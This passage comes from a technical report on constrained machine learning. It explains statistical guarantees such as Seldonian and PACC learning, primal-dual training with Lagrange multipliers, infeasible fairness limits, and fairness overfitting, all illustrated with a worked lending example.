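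So δ refers to runs of the training procedure, not to the share of people harmed. Suppose a delivery robot may have accidents on at most 0.1 per cent of its deliveries, and δ is 5 per cent. The 0.1 per cent refers to deliveries by one trained robot, and the 5 per cent to repetitions of the whole training procedure. Making δ smaller would not change the permitted accident rate.

Thomas and colleagues apply their criterion to the model that the algorithm returns, because it is unsafe to let training choose any model that the data support with 95 per cent confidence. If every candidate has a 5 per cent chance of looking feasible when it isn't, and training can pick whichever candidate looks best, the chance of returning an infeasible model can be as high as 5 per cent times the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, this bound reaches 100 per cent.

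Runs that return no model also count towards the total. Suppose that in 1,000 runs an algorithm returns no model 900 times, a feasible classifier 50 times and an infeasible one 50 times. It meets the criterion with δ = 0.05, yet half of the classifiers it returns are infeasible. A low δ is hard to interpret without knowing how often the algorithm returns a model. Luo and colleagues include this figure in their experiments.

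When there are several constraints, δ can cover each one separately or all of them together. Thomas and colleagues give each constraint its own δ. If the lender limits the gap at each of its two branches, with δ = 0.05 for each, the chance of breaking at least one limit can be as high as 10 per cent. To cap the overall chance at 5 per cent, the lender can use δ = 0.025 for each branch or combine the two limits into one constraint that holds only when both do. In the PACC definition, one δ covers all the constraints and the loss.

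Another standard replaces the failure probability with an average over runs. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) start with a policy known to be safe and use data from it to decide how far a new policy may depart from it. They guarantee that the expected loss on a new case is at most a chosen limit, averaging over both the case and the data used for this decision.

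Meeting a limit on average does not imply meeting the Seldonian criterion, or vice versa. Suppose the lender wants an error rate of at most 15 per cent. If half of all runs give an error rate of 10 per cent and half give 20 per cent, the average meets the limit, but the Seldonian criterion with δ = 0.05 fails because half the runs exceed the limit. If 95 per cent of runs give exactly 15 per cent and the rest give 50 per cent, the Seldonian criterion holds, but the average is 16.75 per cent. An average suits a developer who will train many models and cares about total harm, while a lender that will train one classifier and use it for years has more reason to want a low failure probability.

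### Neither too often nor too rarely

A procedure that succeeds in 99.9 per cent of runs easily meets a requirement of 95 per cent, but it has probably sacrificed accuracy by staying further from the limit than it needed to. Xue and colleagues therefore aim for asymptotically exact satisfaction. If θ̂ₙ is the model trained on n records, the standard is

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\Pr\big(V(\hat\theta_n)\le c\big)\ =\ 1-\alpha.$$

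Here α is the chosen failure probability, like δ above. With α = 0.05, the probability that the trained classifier is feasible must approach 95 per cent as the training set grows. A fixed margin large enough to protect every candidate model usually pushes this probability above 95 per cent, because it is stricter than necessary for models whose constrained quantity varies little between applicants. Xue and colleagues' method adjusts the margin to that variation.

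The result holds as the number of records grows indefinitely, so it doesn't guarantee a 95 per cent chance with, for example, 2,000 records. It also requires the constraint to bind, which means that a classifier chosen for accuracy alone would break it. If that classifier had a gap of 0.01, the chance of meeting a limit of 0.05 would tend to 100 per cent rather than 95.

Xue and colleagues' theory also describes the size of the violations. Suppose sampling error in the approval gap has a standard deviation of 0.01. With α = 0.05, the population gaps from repeated runs would centre on about 0.034. About one run in 20 would exceed the limit of 0.05, but only about one in 100 would exceed 0.057. Most violations would therefore be small, which the Seldonian criterion alone does not ensure. These figures are approximate for the lender because the theory assumes smooth constraints, whereas approvals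 are yes-or-no decisions.

### Constraints that must hold everywhere

In *Everywhere Learning*, Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) study constraints that must hold with probability one over the population. Like Chamon and Ribeiro, they accept a trained model if it satisfies the constraint on at least a share 1 − ε of cases. But they require the loss to be no more than ε above or below L*. No feasible model can achieve a loss below L*, so a model that does must break the constraint somewhere. Training on a sample makes this likely because it enforces the constraint only on the cases in the sample.

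They illustrate the problem by choosing a number θ to minimize the loss (θ − 1)², subject to θ ≤ x for every x that can occur. Here x lies between 0 and 1 and can be arbitrarily close to 0, so the best feasible choice is θ = 0, with a loss of 1. Training on a sample instead sets θ to the smallest x in the sample. If all values of x are equally likely, the smallest of 1,000 is typically about 0.001, so the error is negligible.

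Now suppose that values near 0 are very rare, with a probability of about e^(−1/x) of falling below a small x. The smallest of 1,000 values is then about 0.14, and the smallest of a million is about 0.07. Setting θ = 0.07 violates the constraint in only about one case in a million, but the loss is about 0.86, well below the true optimum of 1. Even a large sample can therefore lead us to underestimate the loss under full compliance. Values near 0 can be arbitrarily rare, so no fixed number of records is enough for every population. This is true even though sample averages converge to population averages at the usual rate for all candidate models, which is enough for ordinary PAC learning.

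Boero and colleagues show that the difficulty disappears if no case influences the solution out of proportion to how often it occurs. They measure this influence with Lagrange multipliers, one for each case, which are the weights that training places on constraint violations. Keeping the multipliers below some ceiling is sufficient. For neural networks, a fixed error may remain in the loss, as in near-PACC learning, but the guarantee on the share of cases is unaffected.

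A developer can also cap the multipliers, but then the constraint no longer has to hold in every case. Capping them is equivalent to letting the model violate the constraint in some cases, with a fixed penalty per unit of violation. The penalty encourages few exceptions.

The paper tests both versions on a network that predicts whether a team of AI agents will solve a coding problem. The problems came from two collections, MBPP and the much smaller HumanEval, and the constraint limited the loss on each example. Compared with ordinary training, the version with capped multipliers raised accuracy by a relative 10.0 per cent on HumanEval and lowered it by a relative 0.7 per cent on MBPP, where the loss rose by 41.1 per cent. Without the cap, nearly all test examples had a loss below 1.5. That is good evidence of fewer extreme errors, but a loss of 1.5 means the network gave the correct answer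 a probability of only about 22 per cent. A model could therefore satisfy a limit of 1.5 on every example and still make many wrong predictions.

In the table below, ε is 0.01 and the failure probability is 0.05 wherever they apply.

| Standard | What the lender is promised | Over what randomness | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical feasibility | A gap of at most 0.05 on the records | None | The population gap may be much larger |
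| PACC, average constraint | With 95% probability, a population gap of at most 0.06 and a nearly optimal error rate, given enough data | The draw of the training data | A gap of 0.06 counts as success |
| PACC, case-by-case constraint | With 95% probability, the rule holds for at least 99% of applicants, given enough data | The draw of the training data | The exceptions may all fall in one group |
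| Seldonian criterion | At least a 95% chance of a population gap of at most 0.05 or no new model | The draw of all the data the algorithm uses | There may be no model, and violations may be large |
| Asymptotically exact satisfaction | A chance of meeting the 0.05 limit that tends to 95% | The draw of an ever larger training set | The chance may be lower with the data at hand |
| Limit on expected loss | An error rate that averages at most 15% over runs | The draw of the data and of a new applicant | Many individual runs may exceed 15% |

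## Why might training end without a model that meets the constraints?

Suppose the lender's training run ends with an approval gap of 0.08 on the training records, over the limit of 0.05. It may be that no model the lender could have chosen meets all the limits, in which case the lender must change its requirements or allow a wider choice of models. Otherwise, such a model exists but training did not find it, and the lender must train differently. Below, "feasible" means feasible on the training data unless stated otherwise.

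### Limits that no model can meet together

A parity limit on its own rarely rules out every model. A classifier that approves everybody equalises approval rates, true positive rates and false positive rates (the share of uncreditworthy applicants whom it approves) across groups. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, it makes 440 errors. Refusing everybody also equalises these rates, but makes 560 errors. Conflicts usually arise when a parity limit is combined with another requirement, such as a cap on errors.

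Sometimes simple arithmetic shows that no model can meet all the constraints. Suppose a lender has 800 applicants in group A, of whom 60 per cent are creditworthy, and 200 in group B, of whom 40 per cent are. A classifier that made no errors would have a gap in approval rates of 20 percentage points. The way to reduce the gap to 5 points with the fewest errors is to approve 30 uncreditworthy applicants in B, each of whom raises B's approval rate by half a point. Refusing creditworthy applicants in A instead would take 120 errors. Any classifier that meets the 5-point limit therefore has an error rate of at least 3 per cent. If the lender also requires an error rate of at most 2 per cent, no classifier can meet both constraints, however large the model.

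Fairness definitions can also conflict with each other. Classifier Y, from the same example, approves 80 per cent of creditworthy applicants and 5 per cent of the rest in both groups. Its precision still differs: 384 of its 400 approvals in A are creditworthy (96 per cent), but only 64 of its 70 approvals in B (91 per cent). Chouldechova (2017), who was studying tools that predict reoffending, explains this kind of conflict in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* with an identity. If a share p of a group is creditworthy, then

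$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\times\text{true positive rate}.$$

When p differs between groups, a classifier with the same precision and true positive rate in each group must have different false positive rates, unless it approves no uncreditworthy applicants. For B to have a precision of 96 per cent and a true positive rate of 80 per cent, its false positive rate would have to be 2.2 per cent, compared with 5 per cent in A.

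Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) prove a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They ask for calibration, which means that among applicants in either group with a score of 0.7, for example, 70 per cent are creditworthy. They also ask that creditworthy applicants have the same average score x in both groups, and that the others have the same average score y. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its share of creditworthy applicants, so

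0.6x + 0.4y = 0.6 for A, and 0.4x + 0.6y = 0.4 for B.

The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction.

Both results apply to exact equality, so allowing a tolerance can remove the conflict. Classifier Y's precision gap is just under 0.05, so it would meet a limit of 0.05 on the gap in each of Chouldechova's three quantities. The conflict is worse when creditworthiness is harder to predict. A classifier that approves 80 per cent of creditworthy applicants and 20 per cent of the rest in each group has a precision of 86 per cent in A and 73 per cent in B, a gap of 0.13.

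### Room to spare, and loosening the limits

Most theorems about constrained training assume strict feasibility, also known as Slater's condition, which is stronger than having a non-empty feasible set. It requires some model θ′ to meet every limit by a margin ξ > 0, so that V(θ′) ≤ c − ξ for each constraint. The lender's gap limit satisfies this with ξ = 0.05, since approving everybody gives a gap of zero. Requiring a gap of exactly zero would not satisfy it, because no model can have a smaller gap.

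Chamon and colleagues assume that some model meets the constraints with room to spare, both on the population and on the training sample. One reason is that sampling error can push a model that is exactly at a limit past it, as in the two-model example earlier. The assumption also keeps the Lagrange multipliers from growing without bound, as shown below.

If the limits turn out to be too strict, the lender can loosen them by hand and retrain. Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023) make the loosening part of training in *Resilient Constrained Learning*. Their method chooses an amount u by which to relax the limit, and charges a price h(u) for it:

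$$\min_{\theta,\;u\ge 0}\ L(\theta)+h(u)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V(\theta)\le c+u.$$

If the gap limit is 0.05 + u, the lender with perfect information about its applicants has a lowest possible error rate of 0.2 × (0.15 − u). If the penalty for loosening the limit by u is 2u², the sum of the error rate and the penalty is smallest at u = 0.05, because loosening the limit further would raise the penalty by more than it lowered the error rate. The limit becomes 0.10 and the error rate falls from 3 per cent to 2 per cent.

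The final model is feasible for a limit of 0.10 but infeasible for the original 0.05. This may be acceptable if the lender chose 0.05, but not if a regulator did. The lender must also choose how heavily to penalize relaxing the limit by u. With a penalty of 20u², the limit would have moved only to 0.055. For any given model, the smallest u that makes it feasible is its excess over the original limit, so the method amounts to penalizing that excess. Its advantage over an ordinary penalty is that it records the relaxed limit and, when there are several constraints, shows which ones were relaxed. Hounie and colleagues tested it on image classification and on federated learning, where many devices train a shared model without pooling their data.

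### The Lagrangian and the multiplier

A feasible model may exist without training finding it. Training usually folds the constraint into the objective, as a penalty does, but with a weight that changes as training goes on. With L(θ) as the training loss and V(θ) as the approval gap, the Lagrangian is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\mu)=L(\theta)+\mu\,[V(\theta)-c],\qquad \mu\ge 0,$$

where μ is the Lagrange multiplier.

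Consider the largest value that the Lagrangian can take for a given model. If the model is over the limit, the bracket is positive and the total grows without end as μ grows. If the model is within the limit, the total is largest at μ = 0, where it equals the loss. Minimising this worst case over θ is therefore the same as solving the constrained problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\mu\ge 0}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta,\mu).$$

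Primal-dual training reverses the order and looks for the μ that makes the minimum over θ as large as possible. This is the dual problem, and it is attractive because for any fixed μ the minimisation over θ is ordinary unconstrained training. In the algorithm of Chamon and Ribeiro, each round trains the model with μ fixed and then updates the multiplier:

$$\mu \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \mu+\eta\,[V(\theta)-c]\}.$$

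The step size η controls how fast the multiplier reacts. It rises while the constraint is broken and falls while the constraint is slack.

The three classifiers from the start of the report had error rates of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.17, with gaps of 0.12, 0.04 and 0 respectively. Suppose that any gap favours A, the limit is 0.05, η = 5, and training starts from μ = 0. Training then proceeds as follows.

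| Round | μ | Total for 1 | Total for 2 | Total for 3 | Lowest | Gap minus limit | New μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 1 | +0.07 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.125 | 0.147 | 0.153 | 1 | +0.07 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.149 | 0.143 | 0.135 | 3 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.132 | 0.146 | 0.148 | 1 | +0.07 | 0.80 |

From the third round on, the multiplier repeats a 12-round cycle in which five rounds select classifier 1 and seven select classifier 3. Whether the final model is feasible depends on when the lender stops. A smaller η would narrow the multiplier's swings, but classifier 2, the best feasible model, would still never have the lowest total.

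The dual problem's best value is about 0.141, at μ ≈ 0.583, where classifiers 1 and 3 tie. The best feasible error rate is 0.15, so the duality gap is 0.009. The duality gap arises because minimising a weighted total can select only models that no blend of other models beats. Using classifier 1 for a random third of applicants and classifier 3 for the rest gives an error rate of 0.147 and an average gap of 0.04, which is the same gap as classifier 2's. In a convex problem, averaging the parameters of two models yields a single model at least as good as such a blend, so the duality gap disappears under strict feasibility. Averaging the parameters of two neural networks is not guaranteed to yield such a model.

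Strict feasibility also caps the best multiplier, μ. If the loss lies between 0 and B, the dual value at μ is at least zero and can't exceed the Lagrangian of the strictly feasible model θ′, which is at most B − μξ. So μ ≤ B/ξ, as Chamon and colleagues show (with several constraints, the cap applies to the sum of the multipliers). Without strict feasibility, there might be no cap. For the lender, B = 1 and ξ = 0.05 give a cap of 20, which is loose.

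### Why some guarantees cover a mixture

Over the lender's 12-round cycle, the approval gaps average exactly 0.05 and the error rates average 14.1 per cent. The average gap results from the way training updates μ. Each round raises μ by at least η times the excess over the limit, so if training starts at μ = 0, the average excess over T rounds is at most μ/(ηT), where μ is the final multiplier. If the multiplier stays below some fixed ceiling, this bound shrinks towards zero as T grows, so the average excess ends up close to zero or below it.

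A developer can keep all the models from the run and pick one at random for each decision. Chamon and colleagues prove that this mixture is approximately feasible on the population, up to sampling error and a term that shrinks as 1/(ηT).

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) uses mixtures for fairness constraints. Its method turns each round into an ordinary classification problem in which some mistakes carry larger penalties than others. With a multiplier of 0.1, for example, the penalty for wrongly refusing a creditworthy applicant would be 1.5 in B and 0.875 in A, and the penalty for wrongly approving an uncreditworthy one would be 0.5 in B and 1.125 in A. The method works with any training program that accepts such penalties, and it returns a random mixture of the resulting classifiers.

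If a lender uses a mixture, two identical applicants can receive different decisions, and one applicant can get a different answer by applying again. The guarantee also relies on repeated draws. A lender that drew one classifier from the example's mixture and used it for everybody would have a five in twelve chance of a gap of 0.12. Mixing a model that breaks a rule with one that follows it achieves little if the rule must hold in every case.

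### What the theorems promise about a single model

A sufficiently flexible model can match the results of a mixture without randomness. The lender could apply classifier 1 to some applicants and classifier 3 to the others, using a fixed rule based on application details. If the rule divides each group in the right proportions, the combined classifier has the same average gap and error rate as the mixture. Chamon and colleagues use this idea to show that the duality gap is zero for a wide enough class of functions, even with non-convex losses, provided that no single input has positive probability.

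A real network can only approximate the functions in such a class. For losses that are convex in the model's output, Chamon and Ribeiro bound the resulting error in the loss by

$$\epsilon_0=(1+\lVert\mu\rVert_1)\,M\nu.$$

- ν is the approximation error, the largest difference in output between any function in the wide class and the nearest network. A richer network makes it smaller.
- M is the most that a loss or constrained quantity can change per unit change in the output, so Mν is the most that approximation can alter either one.
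- ‖μ‖₁ is the sum of the best multipliers for the problem with its limits tightened by Mν. A multiplier measures how much loss the developer could save per unit of loosening, so it converts an error of Mν in a constraint into an error in the loss. The 1 accounts for the direct error in the loss.

With M = 1 and ν = 0.01, the error is 0.016 when the multipliers total 0.6 and 0.21 when they total 20. Strict requirements therefore call for a richer network, which needs more data.

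This bound describes an exact solution of the dual problem, and an actual training run may not reach one. The convergence theorem for Chamon and Ribeiro's algorithm assumes that every round finds a nearly optimal model for the current μ. Even under that assumption, it shows only that the final value of the Lagrangian is close to the best feasible loss. In the lender's cycle, classifier 1 has the lowest total at μ = 0.55, and its Lagrangian of 0.139 is not far from 0.15, but its approval gap is still 0.12. In their follow-up paper, Chamon and colleagues acknowledge that a theorem of this kind does not guarantee that the final model is even approximately feasible.

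Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024) narrowed this gap in the theory in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* by bounding how far a model that minimises the Lagrangian at the best multipliers can exceed the limits. They showed that the excess is small when the network is rich enough, which helps to explain why developers often get good results from the last model of a run. The result relies on conditions that rule out cases like the lender's, where two very different classifiers tie at the best multiplier.

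Rahimi and colleagues study what remains when such ties can occur. The best multiplier determines only an average of the tied models' constraint values, and there may be no single tied model that matches it. They define the closure-realization gap as the largest distance between such an average and the nearest value that a single model attains. Under a further assumption about how solutions on samples approach those on the population, this gap bounds how far over the limit a model can remain as data accumulate. The gap is zero if all the tied models have the same constraint values. In one example they construct, the gap is 1/4, and a learner that picks the wrong tied model exceeds the limit by exactly 1/4 with any amount of data. The example uses kernel methods, a flexible family of models other than neural networks, and it is unclear how often practical problems behave this way.

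### Two attempts to avoid the problem

The augmented Lagrangian changes the penalty for an excess x over a limit to μx + αx², where α > 0, except that the penalty stops falling once the model is far enough inside the limit. In the lender's example with μ = 0 and α = 20, classifier 1 has a total of 0.10 + 20 × 0.07² = 0.198, while classifiers 2 and 3 stay at 0.15 and 0.17. Training now selects classifier 2, and there is no longer a duality gap.

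*AL-COLE* (Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro, 2025) proves that this works for constrained learning in general, under conditions that include continuous losses. Under further smoothness conditions, the guarantee no longer includes the fixed error ε₀, and more data can bring the loss as close as desired to the best feasible one. The paper also proves that the models from successive rounds approach feasibility without averaging if the multipliers converge and each round's minimisation becomes ever more accurate. There is generally no way to ensure that accuracy for a neural network.

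They tested the method on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, with limits on how much predictions could change when a protected attribute changed. The multipliers oscillated much less than in ordinary primal-dual training, and the last model was slightly more accurate and closer to meeting the constraints. The share of predictions that changed with the recorded gender fell from 7.6 to 1.5 per cent. A random mixture of models from ordinary training did about as well, but it requires storing and running many of them.

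*CG4AI* (Magnouche, Driouch and colleagues, 2026) deliberately builds a mixture of several networks. It averages their outputs instead of picking one network at random, so the same input always gets the same answer. It chooses the averaging weights with a linear program, which minimises a weighted sum under linear limits and which software can solve exactly. The program also identifies the constraints that are hardest to meet, and the next network is trained with more emphasis on those. If the program finds weights that meet every listed constraint, the averaged model meets them on the listed inputs.

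In one test, networks with just four hidden neurons were trained to recognise handwritten digits, and each constraint required the correct answer for one training image. With 1,000 images, one version of the system met every constraint. Another version had met 69.7 per cent of them when it reached its limit of 400 networks. An augmented Lagrangian method, applied to a single network of the same size, met 16.7 per cent.

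That last figure is striking because a single network trained without constraints met 99.7 per cent of them. One small network could therefore meet nearly all the constraints, and the augmented Lagrangian run failed because its search did not find such a network. Magnouche and colleagues used only one set-up, so their result is weak evidence about augmented Lagrangians in general, but it shows that a method with good theory can fall far short when the minimisation in each round goes badly.

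### Rates that training cannot follow

Approval rates cause a further difficulty. Because they change in jumps, training needs a surrogate constraint, a smooth stand-in for the rate.

A common surrogate replaces each yes-or-no decision with the model's predicted probability. This can hide a violation. Suppose the classifier approves anyone with a probability above 0.5, and assigns 0.51 to everyone in group A and 0.49 to everyone in group B. The surrogate gap is 0.02, but the classifier approves all of A and none of B.

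A surrogate that never understates the gap avoids this error but may exclude models that meet the original constraint. In this example, the classifier approves an applicant whose score s is above zero, and the decision is counted as 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. The hinge function max(0, 1 + s) is never smaller than the decision, and min(1, s) is never larger. To avoid understating the gap in A's favour, the lender uses the first function for A and the second for B, and it swaps them for the gap in B's favour. The two functions differ by at least 1 at every score, so the two surrogate gaps add up to at least 2, and no model can keep both below 0.05. The surrogate problem is therefore infeasible, although a classifier that approves everybody has no gap and meets the original constraint.

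Cotter and colleagues use surrogates only where training needs them. They describe training as a game in which one player adjusts the model using the surrogates and the other adjusts the weights using the actual rates. They call this the proxy-Lagrangian game because the players have different objectives. In their version, the players also use separate data. The weight on a surrogate rises only while the actual constraint is broken, so a pessimistic surrogate needn't keep affecting the model once the real gap is small enough. The guarantee again covers a random mixture, whose loss is nearly as low as that of the best model that satisfies the surrogates. If no model satisfies them, the guarantee puts no limit on the loss.

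The game also puts a weight on the loss, and all the weights sum to 1. As violations continue, weight moves from the loss to the constraints, and the weight on the loss falls towards zero. Part of the bound on the mixture's excess is an optimisation error divided by the average weight on the loss. If the optimisation error is 0.001, that part is 0.002 at an average weight of 0.5. At an average weight of 0.01 it is 0.1, which is twice the lender's limit.

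### Telling the two causes apart

A multiplier that keeps growing suggests that no feasible model exists, but it can also mean that the search is stuck. If every available model exceeds the limit by at least 0.02, then with η = 5 the multiplier rises by at least 0.1 in every round. A search stuck at a model with an excess of 0.02 produces the same rise, even if a feasible model exists elsewhere.

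A high multiplier may also be temporary. Chamon and colleagues trained an image classifier with a limit on its loss on deliberately corrupted images. The multiplier climbed above 200 early in training, then fell below 0.5 by the end as the model came to meet the limit. A developer who stopped at the peak might have concluded that the limit was impossible to meet.

A falling objective weight in the proxy-Lagrangian game is similarly ambiguous, because it can occur when the problem is infeasible or when it is feasible with only a small margin. Cotter and colleagues prove that the average weight has a positive lower bound if some model meets the constraints with a large enough margin. If the margin is γ and the loss can vary by at most B, the bound is γ/(γ + B) before subtracting optimisation and sampling errors. For γ = 0.05 and B = 1, that is about 0.048, which modest errors would reduce to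 zero.

Proving that no feasible model exists means showing that every possible model breaks at least one constraint. One way is to find weights for which every model's weighted sum of the constrained quantities exceeds the same weighted sum of their limits. On the lender's 1,000 applicants, the error rate plus 0.2 times the approval gap is at least 0.04 for any classifier. A model that met both the 2 per cent error cap and the gap limit would have a total of at most 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.03, so no such model exists. For a neural network, training gives the total for only one model, and another model may have a lower total. Magnouche and colleagues note that exact methods can find the true minimum for linear models and some small networks. For others, their own search is a heuristic.

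The cause can be hard to diagnose. In network-routing experiments by Magnouche and colleagues, the task was to divide internet traffic among routes without overloading any link, and 3 of 41 configurations reached the limit of 999 rounds without fully converging. The researchers suggest allowing more models. For one of the three, however, they report that traffic demand exceeded capacity, which more models could not fix. They also describe the resulting system as feasible, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

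Proving that a feasible model exists is easier than proving that none does, because one example is enough. The lender can train on the constraints alone, without the loss, or start from a trivial model, such as one that approves everybody. Either way, it can then improve accuracy while checking that the model stays within the limits. If training on the constraints alone fails, it can try new starting points, a larger network or a different surrogate. Large multipliers can help show where a constraint is hardest to meet. In Chamon and Ribeiro's experiment on income and gender, each person in the training data had a separate multiplier, and people who were non-white, born outside the United States or married were overrepresented in the fifth with the largest multipliers.

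Even when a multiplier settles into a steady cycle, there may be no single feasible model. Suppose the lender must choose among its three classifiers and requires a gap of at most 0.05 and an error rate of at most 14.5 per cent. No single classifier meets both limits, but a mixture of classifiers 1 and 3 does, so the multipliers need not grow without end. The lender should check the actual rates of each model saved during the run rather than rely on the multipliers or the average. In the original example, where only the gap had a limit, that check would have found classifier 3, which is feasible, but missed classifier 2, which is also feasible and is more accurate.

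## Does a constraint met on the training data hold on new data?

Suppose training has gone as well as it can, the lender's classifier has an approval gap of exactly 0.05 on the training records, and new applicants come from the same population as those records (a later section drops this last assumption). The population gap is still about as likely to be above 0.05 as below it. Training on more records makes the likely excess smaller, but the chance of exceeding 0.05 stays at about one half.

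### Why the odds are even

Xue and colleagues prove that a model that solves the sample version of a constrained problem breaks the population limit with a probability that tends to one half as the sample grows. This happens because the limit costs accuracy. Training uses all the room that the limit allows and stops where the gap on the training records is exactly 0.05. If those records happen to overstate B's approval rate by one percentage point, the population gap is 0.06. If they understate it by one point, the population gap is 0.04. In a large sample such errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, so both directions are equally likely. In symbols,

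$$\sqrt{n}\,\big(V(\hat\theta_n)-c\big)\ \to\ N(0,\sigma^2),$$

where n is the number of records and σ² is the variance, from one record to the next, of the score whose average is the constrained quantity.

With 8,000 training records from A, 2,000 from B and approval rates near one half, the error in the gap has a standard deviation of about 0.0125. The population gap would be above 0.05 in half of training runs, above 0.0625 in about one in six, and above 0.075 in about one in 44. With 100 times as many records, the standard deviation falls to 0.00125, but the population gap would still be above 0.05 in half of the runs.

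A model is less likely to satisfy several binding constraints on new data than just one. Suppose the lender limits the gap at each of its eight branches, and all eight limits bind on the training data. Each branch has its own applicants, so the errors are independent, and all eight limits hold on new data with probability 2⁻⁸, or about 0.4 per cent. In general, K independent binding constraints all hold with probability 2⁻ᴷ.

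Constraints that share applicants also share sampling error. If the lender instead compares A with eight other groups of the same size, A's error enters every comparison. All eight limits hold only if sampling error favors A more than any other group, which has a one-in-nine chance. Two constraints that depend on the same error with opposite signs almost never both hold.

### What the result leaves out for large networks

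Xue and colleagues assume that the number of parameters is fixed, that the loss and the constraint are smooth in the parameters, that only one feasible model is best, and that training on a growing sample converges to it. Large neural networks fit none of these assumptions well. Swapping two hidden neurons changes a network's parameters but not its predictions, so the best parameters are never unique. The network may also have more parameters than there are records.

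The fixed number of parameters matters most. Training tends to favour parameters for which the sample understates the gap. In a small model this effect drops out of the limit because it shrinks roughly as 1/n, faster than the sampling error, which shrinks as 1/√n. A large network can instead memorise individual records. Suppose it has a gap of 0.12 and then memorises 140 of the 2,000 applicants from B as exceptions to approve. B's approval rate on the training records rises by seven points, and the training gap falls to 0.05. New applicants do not match the memorised ones, so the population gap stays near 0.12. Training again on fresh records would produce the same failure nearly every time.

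Failures of equal opportunity can be even harder to detect from the training data. A network that reproduces every training label has a true positive rate of 100 per cent in both groups, so its training gap is zero even if the constraint has had no effect. On new applicants, its true positive rates might be 90 and 75 per cent. For large networks, the chance that the constraint holds on new data may therefore be below 50 per cent, unless training stops well inside the limit.

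### How large the excess can be

An even chance of breaking the limit matters less if the excess is tiny. For one classifier fixed in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says how far a measured rate is likely to stray: the chance that n records understate it by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). When training chooses among M candidates, the chance of being misled can be up to M times as large, as explained earlier. Setting this total equal to δ gives

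$$n=\frac{\log M+\log(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is about 15,000 records for one fixed classifier and 30,000 for a choice among 20.

A scoring formula with adjustable weights has infinitely many settings, so log M is no help. Learning theory replaces it with the VC dimension d, the largest number of cases that the candidates can label in every possible way. For a weighted sum of 99 features plus a constant, d is 100. The sample-size theorem of Chamon and Ribeiro for PACC learning requires

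$$N\ \ge\ C\,\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

records, where C is a constant whose value they leave unspecified. With d = 100, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 1.03 million times C. Halving ε quadruples the number, while cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.0001 adds only about 6 per cent. The theorem requires this many records from every distribution in the problem. If the lender treats B as a distribution of its own, and B makes up a fifth of applicants, it needs about five million applicants, again times C.

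Conversely, if C were 1, then 10,000 records would give an ε of about 0.10, and a classifier with a training gap of 0.05 could have a population gap of 0.15. This ε is much larger than the standard deviation of 0.0125 above because the theorem must hold for every classifier in the class and every possible population.

The two-model counterexample described earlier undermines the theorem's claim about the loss but not its bound on how far a model can exceed the constraint limit c on the population. If every candidate model's constraint value on the sample is within ε of its value on the population, any model with a value of at most c on the sample has a value of at most c + ε on the population, whatever its loss.

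Chamon and Ribeiro conclude that constrained learning is "as hard as" ordinary learning, in the sense that the same classes of models are learnable and the number of records needed grows in the same way with d, ε and δ. They leave out the difficulty of searching for parameters, and acknowledge that even finding feasible ones for a neural network may be challenging. The comparison also relies on the PACC standard, which accepts a model slightly over the limit.

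The theorem gives little practical guidance for large networks. At a VC dimension of one million, it requires C times ten billion records, and networks often predict well after training on far fewer. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how well their constraints hold on new data.

### Fairness overfitting

Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, studied this on the COMPAS data, where the task is to predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. They compared ordinary training with three methods that add a fairness penalty to the loss, and trained each model 1,050 times at each sample size. With all four methods, the difference between men's and women's average predictions was larger on test data than on training data, especially when the training set was small. Some fairness methods slightly reduced this gap between training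 and test data, but others increased it, in some cases to twice its size under ordinary training.

Those methods may still have made the predictions fairer on new data. Suppose ordinary training gives a gap of 0.15 on training data and 0.17 on test data, while training with a fairness penalty gives gaps of 0.01 and 0.05. The penalty doubles the overfitting, from 0.02 to 0.04, but reduces the test gap to less than a third of its original size. A low training gap is a less reliable guide to the gap in the population when the model has been trained to reduce it.

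The test gap can also stay high for reasons other than overfitting. It fell from 0.056 with 250 training records to 0.026 with 2,500 when the penalty was on the difference in average predictions, but stayed near 0.10 as the training set grew when the penalty was on statistical dependence between predictions and sex. Overfitting should shrink with more data, so the second penalty was probably too weak to remove the gap even on the training data.

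Some of the overfitting measured at small sample sizes is noise. Laakom and colleagues test each model on as many records as they train it on. A classifier that approved exactly half of each sex in the population would still show an average gap of about 0.06 on a sample of 200 men and 50 women. The models in the study output probabilities, which vary less than yes-or-no decisions, but the smallest samples still exaggerate how far the population gap exceeds the training gap.

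### Why the smallest group matters most

Laakom and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the average amount of fairness overfitting. For demographic parity with fixed group sizes n_A and n_B, one version is

$$\left(\frac{1}{n_A+2}+\frac{1}{n_B+2}\right)\sqrt{\frac{n\,I}{2}}.$$

n is the total number of records. I is the mutual information between the trained parameters and the training inputs, which measures how much the parameters reveal about those inputs. It is zero if training ignores the data and grows as the model memorises more. The bracket is there because changing one record moves a group's average by roughly one over the group's size.

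The table compares three ways of dividing 1,000 records. The middle column gives the sampling error for a fixed classifier that approves half of each group.

| Records in A and B | Standard deviation of the measured gap | Bound on average overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | 0.032 | 0.089√I |
| 800 and 200 | 0.040 | 0.139√I |
| 950 and 50 | 0.073 | 0.453√I |

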